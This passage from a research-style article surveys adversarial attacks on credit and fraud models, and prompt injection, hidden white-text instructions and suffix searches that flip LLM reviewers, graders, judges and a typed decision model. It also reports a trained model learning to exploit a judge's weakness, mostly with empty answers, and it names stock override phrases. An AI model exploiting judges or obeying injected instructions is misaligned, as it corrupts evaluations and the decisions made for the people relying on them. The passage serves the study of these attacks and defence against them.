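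An attacker can also prepare the input on a surrogate model and submit it to the target once. Dyrmishi and colleagues measure how well this works by the transfer rate, the share of inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the target.

Suppose the applicant fits her own scorecard to public loan records and gets

*z* = −1.9 + 3.6*d* − 0.6*y* + 0.35*q*.

The surrogate's weights have the same signs as the lender's and similar sizes. If she falsely claims one extra year in her job, the surrogate gives a default probability of 17%, which is low enough for approval, but the real scorecard gives 21.4% and the lender declines her. With two extra years, the surrogate gives 10% and the real scorecard 14%, and she gets the loan. The surrogate is more reliable for finding which way to change the inputs than for finding the exact boundary, so an attacker without feedback has to change them by more than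 the surrogate requires.

Models trained on similar data share errors because many errors come from the data. If people with landlines repaid more often in the records that two lenders bought, both lenders' models will overrate applicants with landlines. Where the records contain no cases, both models have to extrapolate, and models of the same type tend to do so in similar ways. A scorecard and a tree ensemble extrapolate differently, though, so an attack that relies on extreme values may work on one and fail on the other. Errors that come from how one model was trained, such as from its random starting point, are less likely to recur in another.

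The evidence on whether attacks transfer from a surrogate to the target is mixed. Brendel and colleagues cite image tests in which attacks prepared on several surrogates succeeded up to 100% of the time. They also cite a 2017 competition in which training the target on attacks made against other models stopped nearly every attack. An attacker can get a closer surrogate by training it on the target's answers, but that requires the queries that the surrogate was meant to avoid. Some attackers prepare an input on a surrogate, then use a small number of queries to the target to adjust it. Inputs can also transfer between routers.

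### What a refusal letter reveals

Some systems disclose information that an attacker would otherwise have to search for. US lenders must give a refused applicant the main reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. If the reasons are her low income and short time in the job, she knows two fields that count against her and which way to change them, but not by how much.

A *counterfactual explanation* tells an outsider how far her application was from the boundary. It describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have been approved with an income of $79,000". She learns from one refusal what the ten-query bisection would have found.

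With a second counterfactual, the applicant can work out how to combine two changes. Suppose the lender adds that 3.2 years in the job would also have been enough. Closing the gap then takes either 1.2 more years or a fall in *d* from 0.400 to 0.253. One extra year covers about 85% of the gap, and claiming an income of about $53,000 covers the rest. She has found the combined lie from the previous section without making another query. The calculation is exact only for a linear model, but a counterfactual from any model gives the attacker a point near the boundary from which to start an attack such as HopSkipJump.

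Withholding explanations would hurt honest applicants, who can use them to decide whether to borrow less or wait. The lender could instead limit its counterfactual explanations to facts it verifies. If it checks income with employers, for example, knowing the required income is of little use to an applicant who would lie about hers.

### What a query costs

Counting queries treats a refusal as no more costly than an approval. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that security systems punish some queries and ignore others. Someone who uploads a banned image may lose the account, while an innocent upload costs almost nothing. They write the attacker's cost as

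*Q*(total) × *c*₀ + *Q*(flagged) × *c*(flagged),

where a flagged query is one that gets the answer the attacker wants to avoid. They then counted both kinds of query in attacks on an image classifier. The table includes RayS, an attack that tries changing blocks of pixels in opposite directions. Within each kind of limit, the attacks had to reach the same median size of change.

| Attack | Limit on the change | All queries | Flagged queries |
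|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Total distance | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| HopSkipJump | Total distance | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to any pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | Largest change to any pixel | 328 | 244 |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. To reduce that share, Debenedetti and colleagues borrowed a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to try every floor in order, starting at the bottom.

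In the loan example, the applicant would start at $100,000 and lower her claimed income in steps of $49. She would be refused only once, after 431 approvals. If she can accept two refusals, she can take steps of about $1,560 until the first, go back one step and continue in steps of $49 until the second, for a total of 30 applications. The bisection took ten applications, three of which were refused.

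Debenedetti and colleagues tested the idea on a commercial filter for adult images, using 200 pictures. Their modified version of RayS needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, compared with 225 queries and 172 flags for the original. The changes to the pictures were noticeable but preserved their content. The filter's operator didn't penalize flagged queries, so they estimated the penalty from Facebook's published rules. At seven violations per account, the attacker would use up about 12 accounts instead of 25.

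Minimizing only refusals can also waste queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that some of these stealthy attacks make a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. On a platform with a daily posting limit, the unflagged queries could use up more accounts than the flagged ones. Their search therefore weights the two kinds of query. If a refusal counts nine times as much as an approval, the search tests a point one tenth of the way from the approved input to the refused one, instead of halfway. With this and a similar change to the gradient estimate, they cut the weighted total of queries by up to 40% in some settings.

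*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects more bluntly that even a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender. This seems right for loans, where the attacker is worse off than on social media because approvals are risky too. Each one involves a signed application with a false income. Testing the lies on other lenders doesn't help much, since each credit check adds 0.3 to *z*, and two checks cancel out more than a year of invented employment. A lone applicant is therefore far more likely to use a refusal letter or a surrogate than HopSkipJump.

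Bisection takes almost no effort if the lender offers an online eligibility check that needs no documents and leaves no mark on the credit file. Support tickets are also easy to send, though the sender may have to wait for a reply to find out which team got the ticket. With card payments, the bank may block the card after a few refusals, so a thief with one stolen card has far fewer tries than a gang with thousands of cards.

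### Defences and how attackers respond

*Rate limits* restrict how often someone can query the model. OWASP recommends a limit for each user and another for all users together, since one attacker may control many accounts. The limits have to be low, because Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, enough for a 1,000-query attack in 34 seconds. A limit of ten queries a day would stretch that attack to 100 days, but the applicant could still finish her bisection the same day. OWASP also allows exceptions where a limit would block real-time work, including some fraud detection, because a payment processor can't stop scoring payments.

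*Coarser outputs* make each query less informative. If the lender hides the probability, copying the scorecard takes about 30 decisions, ten for each input, instead of four scores. The extra queries are a real obstacle if each one is a loan application, but trivial if queries are free. Brendel and colleagues showed that a defence achieves little if it only hides the gradient. They attacked two networks trained with defensive distillation, which makes gradients vanish. FGSM failed on both, but the Boundary Attack succeeded with very small changes to the inputs.

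*Similar-query detection* looks for signs that someone is searching for the boundary. A search needs many nearly identical inputs, so the defender stores a compact fingerprint of each query and compares new queries with the stored ones. If a match is too close, the system rejects the query or bans the account. Bans alone don't work against someone who can open new accounts, so Blacklight, a leading system of this kind, compares queries across all accounts. Its designers reported that no attack they tried succeeded.

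Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used the systems' rejections to get around Blacklight and three similar defences. Their method, OARS, first submits inputs with different amounts of random variation to find how different two queries must be to avoid a match. It then runs an ordinary attack with that much variation and draws a new input whenever the system rejects one. Success rates against the best defence rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. The attacks also succeeded after several modifications to the defences.

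The contest between attackers and detector designers remains unsettled. In January, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presented an attack that needs only the model's decisions and varies its queries so much that Blacklight never detected it, though Blacklight caught the competing attacks at least 95% of the time. In June, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) described a new detector and tested it against OARS versions of the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, although the researchers say this doesn't rule out a successful attack. Designers of earlier detectors also reported near-perfect results before someone built an attack specifically against those detectors.

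Most of this work concerns images, where two nearly identical uploads are suspicious in themselves. But thousands of honest loan applicants have similar incomes, debts and jobs, so a lender that rejected every close match would turn away good customers. The lender usually knows who is applying, though, so it can easily catch someone who reports an income of $75,000 on Monday and $87,500 on Tuesday without any fingerprinting. A fraud ring that submits each variation under a different stolen identity is much harder to catch, because each application looks like an ordinary one from a new customer.

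## How vulnerable are credit and fraud models when inputs must stay realistic?

An attack is useful only if it produces a *feasible input*, one that obeys the rules of the data and that the attacker could submit. The loan applicant couldn't submit the change that FGSM produced, which included six extra months in her job and half an enquiry fewer. If the form asks for completed years, her time in the job rounds down to two years, and her credit file still shows two enquiries. Only the 14% overstatement of her income remains, which gives a default probability of 27%, so the lender declines her.

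### Fields that can't change and figures that must agree

An attacker can't change some fields, such as a date of birth or the enquiries on a credit file. Dyrmishi and colleagues call this constraint mutability. Other rules limit the values a field can take. For example, an age must be a whole number within a sensible range, and a loan purpose must come from the list. The hardest rules to satisfy are those that relate fields to each other, such as the rule that total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. Similarly, a $20,000 loan over 36 months at 12% a year has a monthly instalment of $664, so an attack that changes only the instalment, to $500, makes the loan's terms inconsistent.

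The lender's software calculates the loan instalment from the applicant's entries, so one false entry also changes features she may not know about. That makes an attack harder to plan. A card thief has the same problem. He chooses the amount, merchant and time of a payment, but the processor counts the card's payments over the past hour, and every trial payment raises that count.

Researchers follow these rules unevenly. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 took some account of feasibility. Valid types and ranges were considered in 38 studies, fixed fields in 33, and relations between fields in 28, but only 13 studies covered all three. Only six considered whether the altered case still deserved its original label, which is the problem with the newly unemployed applicant. Only five of the 53 focused on finance, so the evidence on credit and fraud comes from few teams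 and few datasets.

Testing a model with attacks that ignore the rules for realistic inputs can make it look weaker or stronger than it is. It looks too weak if the tester counts impossible applications as successful attacks, and it may look too strong if the tester discards them afterwards, because an attack designed to obey the rules might have succeeded. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared unrestricted attacks with attacks that obeyed the rules on more than 200 neural models. Among models with ordinary training, it found no relation between how well a model withstood one kind and how well it withstood the other. A lender that chose its model by the unrestricted test could easily pick one that withstands realistic attacks poorly.

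### Attacks that obey the rules

In an early test on a real system, Ghamizi and co-authors attacked a major bank's credit scoring in 2020. They found that standard gradient attacks did not produce valid applications, so they used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many altered copies of an input, combines and mutates the more promising ones, and repeats. They optimized for four aims at once: a wrong decision, a small change to the input, compliance with the bank's rules and a large overdraft. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, this was the only one of the 53 studies to measure success by the money the bank would lose. The method's main inconvenience was having to set the weight of each aim by hand.

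MOEVA, a more general version from a year later, balances the aims automatically. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients, so it also works on tree ensembles.

The gradient-based alternative is to build the rules into PGD. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, do this by changing what the attack maximizes:

*L′*(*x*) = *L*(*x*, *y*) − Σ penalty(*x*, ω).

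The sum runs over all the rules ω. Each penalty is zero if the input obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the rule that open accounts can't outnumber total accounts, the penalty can be the number of open accounts in excess of the total. The attack therefore looks for an input that makes the model produce a wrong output while keeping any rule violations small.

Their attack, CAPGD, adds several improvements to an earlier one of this type, CPGD:

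- After each step, a repair operation recalculates every field that follows from others, such as the instalment.
- The step size halves whenever the search stops making progress, while CPGD shrinks it on a fixed schedule.
- Each step keeps some of the direction of the previous one.
- The attack starts once from the true application and once from a random point nearby, in case the first start leads into a region with no valid inputs.

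A combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first because it is fast, then uses MOEVA on the cases where CAPGD failed.

Simonetto and colleagues tested these attacks on five types of neural network, using a Lending Club credit dataset with 28 features and nine rules relating them. They attacked only loans that the model had correctly refused, and they counted an invalid input as a failed attack. The table gives the percentage of all the loans a model should refuse that it still refused.

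| Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Four of the five models fail almost completely against CAA, but a lender that had tested only with CPGD would have concluded that all five were completely safe. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary loans, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the weakness either. The exception, STG, learns to switch off some of its inputs, which may protect it by making it rely less on the fields an attacker can exploit.

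Rules clearly slow an attacker down, but more rules don't necessarily make a model safe, and a short test can't show whether an attack is impossible or just slow. On a dataset of network traffic with 360 rules, CAPGD failed against all five models, and MOEVA with its usual 100 rounds of search had no effect on two and almost none on a third. With 200 rounds, that third model and one that had already weakened both fell below 40%, and after 1,000 rounds both were at zero. Two models held out throughout. In the same team's benchmark, every malware detector also withstood CAA. That dataset has 24,222 features, and most of them appear in each of its seven rules.

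Fraud detection has received less attention. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Cartella and co-authors, who adapted the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump to fraud data. They added strict checks on data types and measured the size of a change by how likely a human inspector was to check the altered field. This measure suits a bank better than straight-line distance, because a fraud analyst who checks the amount first may never look at the time of day.

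### Models that need no training, and attacks that transfer

CAPGD needs access to the model's internals and MOEVA needs many scores from the model, so a loan applicant can't use either directly on the lender's model. She could run them on a surrogate model and submit the result once.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works, focusing on two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Developers train a tabular foundation model once, on artificial tables. A lender then gives it a new application along with a *context* of up to 10,000 past loans and their outcomes, and the model predicts the new loan's outcome without further training.

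These models were about as easy to attack as conventional ones. On the Lending Club data, CAA cut the share of bad loans refused from 59.7% to 9.0% for TabPFNv2 and from 59.6% to 10.2% for TabICL. The share fell from 67.9% to 10.3% for XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, and from 64.6% to 27.5% for a random forest.

Transferred attacks were often as damaging as direct ones. Applications altered to fool VIME also fooled XGBoost, which refused only 10.2% of them. The random forest refused 6.5%, compared with 27.5% in the direct attack, so the higher figure reflected a weak direct search rather than a strong model. STG again held up well, refusing about 60% or more of the bad loans whichever other model the attack came from.

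An outsider would probably do worse than this, because the conventional models in the test had all learned from the same loan records. But a foundation model is a convenient surrogate because the attacker only has to collect some examples, without training anything. Attacks prepared on TabPFNv2 cut the share of bad loans that XGBoost refused to 32.7%, less than half its normal rate. The researchers also gave a foundation model only a tenth of the target's context, or different loans from the same source, and concluded that limited knowledge of the context may be enough for an attack.

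### The Lending Club experiment

Niewzwaag and colleagues (September 2026) gave the attacker much less freedom. They trained a logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer to tell repaid loans from defaults. They restricted the gradient attacks to four numbers: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance and the share of the card limit in use. FGSM and PGD could move each number by up to a tenth of its range, while DeepFool had no such limit. A fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, pushed randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum and could also change the loan's purpose or the postcode.

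The restriction made the attack much weaker. In a preliminary run where PGD could change every field by the same amount, it reduced the AUC to 0.74. (The AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so random guessing scores 0.5.) When PGD could change only the four fields, the AUC was about 0.87, compared with 0.90 on unaltered loans.

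A lender cares more about the defaulters it misses. The table gives the share of defaulters each model flagged, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Attack on the test loans | Logistic regression | Neural network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 73.7% | 74.3% | 73.9% |
| FGSM | 65.2% | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| PGD | 65.2% | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepFool | 56.1% | 64.4% | 60.2% |

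Each test set held about 12,300 defaulters, so DeepFool made the transformer miss roughly 1,900 more of them. At the dataset's average loan size of $14,114, the lender would have lent them about $27 million. Overall accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 79.5%, because four out of five loans in the data are good.

Another table in the same study shows a larger fall for the transformer under DeepFool, from 75.9% to 50.5%, which would mean about 3,100 more missed defaulters. That table is also labelled five-fold, but the averaged counts of predicted defaults match the smaller fall, so 1,900 is the safer figure.

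Even these restricted attacks are not entirely realistic. Niewzwaag and colleagues treat all four numbers as self-reported, but lenders usually get card balances from a credit bureau, so applicants can't simply lie about them. The attacks also change income and the debt ratio separately, although a higher income should lower the ratio by a matching amount.

The size of the changes is also a problem. The highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million, so a tenth of the full range would be $870,000. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling the data, so the size of the change in dollars depends on their cutoff. If they had cut incomes off at $250,000, the change would be $25,000, or 39% of the median income, and checking a payslip would reveal a false statement that large.

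Other features of the data may make the models look stronger than a lender's would be. An AUC of 0.90 is very high for consumer loans, and the same procedure reached only about 0.70 on loans from Prosper, another US platform. Some field in the Lending Club subset may reveal more about the outcome than a lender would normally know. If the gradient attacks couldn't change that field, it would also have limited the damage. On Prosper, DeepFool cut the neural network's AUC from 0.698 to 0.545, so the network ranked applicants only slightly better than chance.

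CAA left most neural models refusing fewer than one bad loan in ten. Its results differ from these partly because the data are different and partly because the attackers are allowed to change different things. A lender can't assume either figure applies to its own model. It first has to list the fields its applicants can alter and by how much, which depends more on its document checks than on its model.

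### Does training on attacked loans help?

*Adversarial training* adds attacked cases with their correct labels to the training data. Niewzwaag and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training set with such cases. After training on PGD attacks, the transformer had an AUC of 0.980 on loans altered by PGD and caught 94.9% of the defaulters among them.

These numbers are too good to take at face value, because an attack shouldn't make defaulters easier to find. On unaltered loans, the original transformer had an AUC of 0.906, and the retrained one caught only 71.0% of defaulters.

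The results for good loans suggest an explanation. The retrained transformer correctly passed 87.2% of good loans, with or without the attack. The original models' results on good loans also stay the same to three decimal places under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. The attacks in this test evidently altered only the loans of defaulters, so a model that learned to recognize the alteration could catch nearly all the altered loans without getting any better at judging credit.

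Niewzwaag and colleagues partly accept this. They explain that FGSM and PGD shift the four fields by a fixed amount, which the retrained model learns to recognize. But that model might well refuse a good borrower who exaggerates her income a little, because in its training data only defaulters had figures like hers. Altering the repaid loans in the same way and counting how many the model then refused would show whether this happens.

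It also matters whether the researchers computed new attacks for each retrained model. They don't say, and their logistic regression results indicate that they didn't. A targeted FGSM step computed on a linear model can't raise that model's risk score for any defaulter, so the share of defaulters it catches can't rise. Yet for the logistic regression with FGSM training, that share rose from 72.8% on unaltered loans to 86.2% on attacked ones. Unless there was an error in the code, the altered loans must have come from an attack on another model, most likely the original one.

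The experiment therefore covers an attacker who prepared his application against the lender's old model and doesn't know that the lender has replaced it. An attacker who adapts to the new model could do much better. With logistic regression, he would only have to reverse the attack. FGSM shifts every defaulter's four fields by the same amounts, except for values already at the end of their range. If that shift raises the new model's risk score, the opposite shift lowers it equally. He might then benefit from claiming a lower income, which few lenders would think to check.

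Training on DeepFool produced less dramatic results. The retrained transformer caught 73.9% of defaulters on unaltered loans and 72.7% under DeepFool, which the researchers take as evidence that the decision boundary was genuinely strengthened. That may be right, but if the DeepFool cases also came from the original model, they no longer lie close to the new model's boundary and are a poor test of how hard that boundary is to cross. Training on gradient attacks alone gave no protection against random noise. The researchers recommend training on a mixture of all four attacks, which gave the transformer fairly even results, though the same doubts apply to those results.

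Simonetto and colleagues provide better evidence, because they ran CAA against the retrained models themselves. On the credit data, retrained TabTransformer refused 70.3% of bad loans under attack, up from 7.9%, and RLN refused 63.0%, up from 0.0%. Both did slightly worse under attack than on unaltered loans. VIME improved only to 10.4%. TabNet no longer refused any bad loans, even without an attack. STG, the most robust model before retraining, refused 15.6% of bad loans when they were unaltered, down from 66.4%.

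These failures probably depend on details of the training. Djilani and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, report a score of 81.5% under attack for an STG model with adversarial training on the same dataset. The measure covers only bad loans, so a model that refused every applicant would score 100%. Any lender that retrains its model should therefore also check how many good borrowers the new model rejects.

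To defend foundation models, Djilani and colleagues left the model unchanged and replaced past loans in its context with attacked versions, keeping the correct outcomes. This raised the share of bad loans refused under attack from about 10% to as much as 41% on the credit data, and worked better than retraining the model's weights. The defence takes little compute, but more than half of the bad loans would still be approved.

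### Making lies expensive

Most of these tests limit how far the attacker can change an input. In 2022, Kireev and colleagues proposed limiting how much the attacker can spend instead. As Dyrmishi and colleagues describe it, the method represents each feasible version of an application as a node in a graph and each permitted change as an edge with a price, then searches for the cheapest path to an approval. A lender can then compare the price of that path with what the attacker stands to gain.

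Suppose a forged payslip costs $100 and a false start date costs nothing because the lender never checks it. The applicant's cheapest attack is to claim two extra years in her job, which lowers her predicted default probability to 14%. If the lender keeps the same scorecard but starts calling employers to check start dates, the cheapest attack becomes a forged payslip showing an income of $79,000. This is still profitable for someone who plans to disappear with $20,000. If the lender also gets income figures directly from employers, she may need an accomplice at her employer, and the attack may no longer be worthwhile.

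Kireev et al. also argue that an attack is a real threat whenever a feasible input gets the attacker the result he wants, even if the correct answer has changed too. This definition suits a lender that wants to know who will respond to its rules. It is less suitable for counting model errors, because it would include an applicant who gets approved by paying off her card.

A lender can use the same prices in training to focus on profitable attacks, which avoids losing accuracy to protect against changes nobody would make. But the prices are guesses, and the real ones can fall quickly. If a website starts selling convincing payslips for $5, a model trained on the old prices protects against the wrong attacks.

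Designers can instead restrict the model by making it *monotonic*, which means fixing the direction in which each input may move the score. For example, they might ensure that a higher income never raises the estimated risk. This gives complete protection for a field that an attacker can move only in a direction that never lowers her risk score. An applicant can add enquiries to her credit file but can't remove them, so if more enquiries never lower the score, she can't gain from that field except by waiting for old enquiries to expire.

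Monotonicity prevents a risk score from dropping when someone claims *less* income, so it would rule out some of the odd behaviour that a model might learn from adversarial training. It doesn't protect against lies that make an applicant look better. The scorecard is already monotonic, as every linear model is, and the applicant still got her loan by overstating her income and her time in the job.

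A monotonic model also makes the worst case easy to calculate. Suppose the applicant claims an income of $53,000 and three years in her job, which gives a default probability of 19.9%, just below the 20% cutoff for approval. The lender believes that people overstate their income by at most 10% and their time in a job by at most one year. At worst, then, she earns about $48,200 and has been in her job for two years. The scorecard gives 32% for those figures, so the lender should check her documents before it pays out. If the result had been below 20%, no lie within those limits could have changed the decision, and the lender could have skipped the check. This method takes one extra calculation, however many fields there are, and also works for monotonic tree ensembles. With other models, the lender has to search for the worst combination and may miss it.

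### Do real fraudsters attack models this way?

Apruzzese and co-authors objected in 2022 that real attackers rarely compute gradients. The people who wore masks to fool ID.me and the bank customers who split deposits are consistent with this, since neither group needed to know anything about a model. Simonetto and colleagues cite a 2024 study of security incidents by Grosse and co-authors as evidence that evasion attacks happen in practice, but that claim is broader than saying fraudsters run attacks like CAA on lenders.

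The objection is strongest against the results for CAA. An attacker needs a suitable surrogate model, must know the lender's features and must turn the altered numbers into a believable application. Most borrowers would find it far easier to forge a payslip. A low score under CAA therefore shows what a capable attacker could do, but is a poor forecast of near-term losses.

This objection is weaker against the Lending Club results, because an applicant can guess most of the changes FGSM would make. Applicants know to claim more income and less debt, and FGSM does the same if the model's weights have the expected signs. FGSM reduces the share of defaulters the transformer catches from 75.8% to 65.9%, while random noise, which ignores the direction, reduces it only to 73.9%. DeepFool reduces it to 60.2%, but DeepFool can also make larger changes than FGSM, so probably only part of the difference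 between them comes from better use of the gradient.

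## How are agents that read text pushed into wrong scores and decisions?

A number on a loan form must meet many constraints, but almost any text is a valid input. In the box for the loan's purpose, an applicant can write one sentence, three paragraphs or a string of unrelated words. If a language model reads that box and its output affects the decision, the applicant has far more freedom to influence the decision there than in the income field.

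### How a yes-or-no verdict becomes a boundary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next. An operator can use the model as a judge by asking it a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is correct, and comparing the scores for "yes" and "no".

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write this comparison as a formula. By the time the model answers, it has condensed everything it read into a long list of numbers *h*, its last hidden state. Each token's score is a weighted sum of those numbers, so the difference between two scores is a weighted sum as well:

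*F* = *z*(no) − *z*(yes) = (*w*(no) − *w*(yes)) · *h* + *b*.

The verdict is "no" if *F* is positive and "yes" if it is negative. This has the same form as the lender's scorecard, with *F* as the log-odds of "no" against "yes". If *F* is 2 and we ignore all other tokens, "yes" has a probability of 12%. Added text that lowers *F* by 3 raises the probability to 73%.

The boundary *F* = 0 is flat in the space of hidden states, but an attacker chooses words, and the network that turns words into *h* is highly nonlinear. Two sentences with the same meaning can therefore fall on opposite sides of the boundary, and the attacker has to search for words that put *h* on the desired side.

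Li and colleagues took the tokens that each judge model predicted were likely to appear where the answer should be, built strings of up to seven tokens from the likeliest ones, and kept the strings that turned "no" into "yes". They tested six general-purpose models on four sets of mostly mathematical questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, more than 90% of the correct "no" verdicts flipped for at least one string in the pool when it replaced the whole answer. One pool held 936 strings. The median single string flipped about 30% of the verdicts, which is the better estimate for an attacker with one try.

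Replacing the whole answer is a worst case, because the judge has no wrong solution to assess. Li and colleagues also tested adding the strings to the end of the wrong solution. The rate was then 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialized maths judge, 27.5% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma models. Two other specialized judges never changed their verdicts.

The strings look fairly ordinary. Their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, was between 1 and 100, compared with a million or more for strings from gradient attacks, so a filter that rejects gibberish would miss many of them. Li and colleagues worry less about outsiders than about training, where developers use judges to reward another model's answers. In their unprotected training runs, the model learned to exploit the judge's weakness without being shown an attack, and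 88% of the wrongly rewarded answers were empty.

### Instructions, false claims and triggers

Text can push a model toward a wrong output in three ways, and a single message can combine them.

| Added text | Example in the loan-purpose box | Correct decision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | A demand that the model approve the loan whatever the criteria | Unchanged |
| False claim | A statement that her income has risen since her last payslip | Depends on whether the policy accepts unverified statements |
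| Trigger | A few words that say nothing about her but shift the score | Unchanged |

False claims are the hardest to classify. If the lender's policy lets applicants update their income in writing, a model that accepts a false figure has still applied the policy correctly, as it would with a forged payslip. If the policy accepts only documents as evidence of income, the model has used a source it should have ignored.

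A trigger is most similar to the numerical attacks in earlier sections. It works by its effect on the score rather than by what it asks for or claims, so a person reading it may not know its purpose.

### Hidden messages in papers and essays

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested instructions and false claims on models acting as scientific reviewers. They hid the text in the bottom corner of a paper's last page, in one-point white type. Human readers don't see it, but software that converts the PDF to plain text passes it to the model. Each model scored a paper from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, and a total above 20 out of 35 counted as some form of acceptance.

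The 15 attacks included disguised instructions, requests presented as software tests, and invented endorsements. For seven of the 13 models, the table gives the percentage-point change in the share of papers accepted under the most and least successful attacks.

| Model | Most successful attack | Least successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | +86.3 | −11.5 |
| Gemma 3 | +81.6 | −8.9 |
| Falcon 3 | +66.8 | −33.3 |
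| Qwen3 | +37.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An author who chose an attack without knowing its effect could easily have harmed the paper's chances. For example, hidden text claiming that a workshop had unanimously endorsed the paper lowered the average score Falcon 3 gave by about four points. Model size didn't predict safety either, since Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have similar numbers of parameters but were not equally safe. With Tulu 3, 11 of the 15 attacks raised the acceptance rate by exactly the same amount. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model fell back on a default score instead of responding to the text's content.

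One attack added 1.84 points to the average score GPT-5-Mini gave papers, but none of the 15 attacks changed its acceptance rate. The higher scores would still be a problem for an operator that ranks papers by score.

The 86.3-point rise is described in the abstract as a "decision flip rate" but defined in the results table as an increase in acceptances. The two can differ because, in the increase, a paper that moves from accept to reject cancels out one that moves the other way. Not every new acceptance is an error, because human reviewers had accepted 45 of the 200 papers. Accepting any of another 30 is clearly an error, because they were empty conference templates. Commercial models were tested on only 50 papers because of cost, so the rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from about six papers. The attacks were fixed in advance, so GPT-5's result shows resistance to these 15 texts, not to an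 attacker who keeps adjusting the message.

It is harder to say when a school essay's score is wrong. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) examines language models as graders of Estonian exam essays and evaluates risks including prompt injection. The essays are graded on nine criteria worth three points each, one of which is whether the title is "captivating".

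Human graders often disagree about essay scores. In Estonia's 2024 upper secondary exam, 8.5% of essays needed a third grader because the first two scores were more than 30% apart. In the trial exam data, one grader gave an essay 19 points and another gave it zero, although Karjus and colleagues suspect a data error. A model's score can therefore differ from a human's by several points without any attack. To measure an injection's effect, a tester should score many essays with and without the added text and average the differences. Comparing the model's score with an independent human score can reveal an attack, but only if the attack raises the score by more than graders usually disagree.

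### What Jev returns

Language models can write anything, a common problem that typed decision models avoid. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) describes TypeSafe's Jev as the first such model in commercial use. The developer writes a trusted question with fixed answer options, and the application adds the untrusted content, such as an email or a support ticket, in a separate field. Jev returns a probability for every option in about 0.3 seconds and costs about four cents per million input tokens.

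Jev accepts three kinds of question: whether a statement is true, which of up to 255 options to choose, and which level applies on an ordered scale. For scales, it also returns the average level, weighted by probability. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ticket about a crashing app and a question about how soon the customer needs help. If level 0 (no urgency) gets a probability of 5%, level 1 gets 10% and level 2 (today or sooner) gets 85%, the score is 0.10 × 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 1.80.

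Fixed options limit the damage an attacker can do, because Jev can't write a false letter to a customer or invent a new action. But they don't stop an attacker from making Jev pick the wrong option from the developer's list, for example to get a refund ticket into the urgent queue.

### The search that flipped Jev

Liu and colleagues first added common injected instructions to emails and asked Jev whether each email mentioned a machine-learning course. Some instructions demanded a particular answer, in one case thirty times. Others told Jev to ignore previous instructions or included a forged copy of its own output. They compared each altered email with the original and with a version containing a harmless addition. In 10,240 paired tests, no instruction changed a correct answer. Many of those tests reused the same emails, so they are not all independent, but five of the instructions also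 failed on all 264 documents tested from nine other datasets.

They then replaced the fixed instructions with a search that adds a short suffix to the document and tries to raise the probability of "no" where the correct answer is "yes":

1. Start from a short seed text.
2. Make 64 variants by replacing, inserting, deleting or moving words, and sometimes by adding random characters.
3. Send each variant to Jev with the document and read the probability of "no".
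4. Keep the 16 best suffixes and make new variants from them.
5. When a suffix pushes "no" above 50%, query it three more times and accept it if at least two of those queries also flip the answer.

A suffix could have at most 32 tokens and couldn't contain words that name the subject of the question. If the question was whether a news story was about sports, for example, the suffix couldn't mention a team or a league. The word restriction kept the correct answer the same, so a flipped answer was an error.

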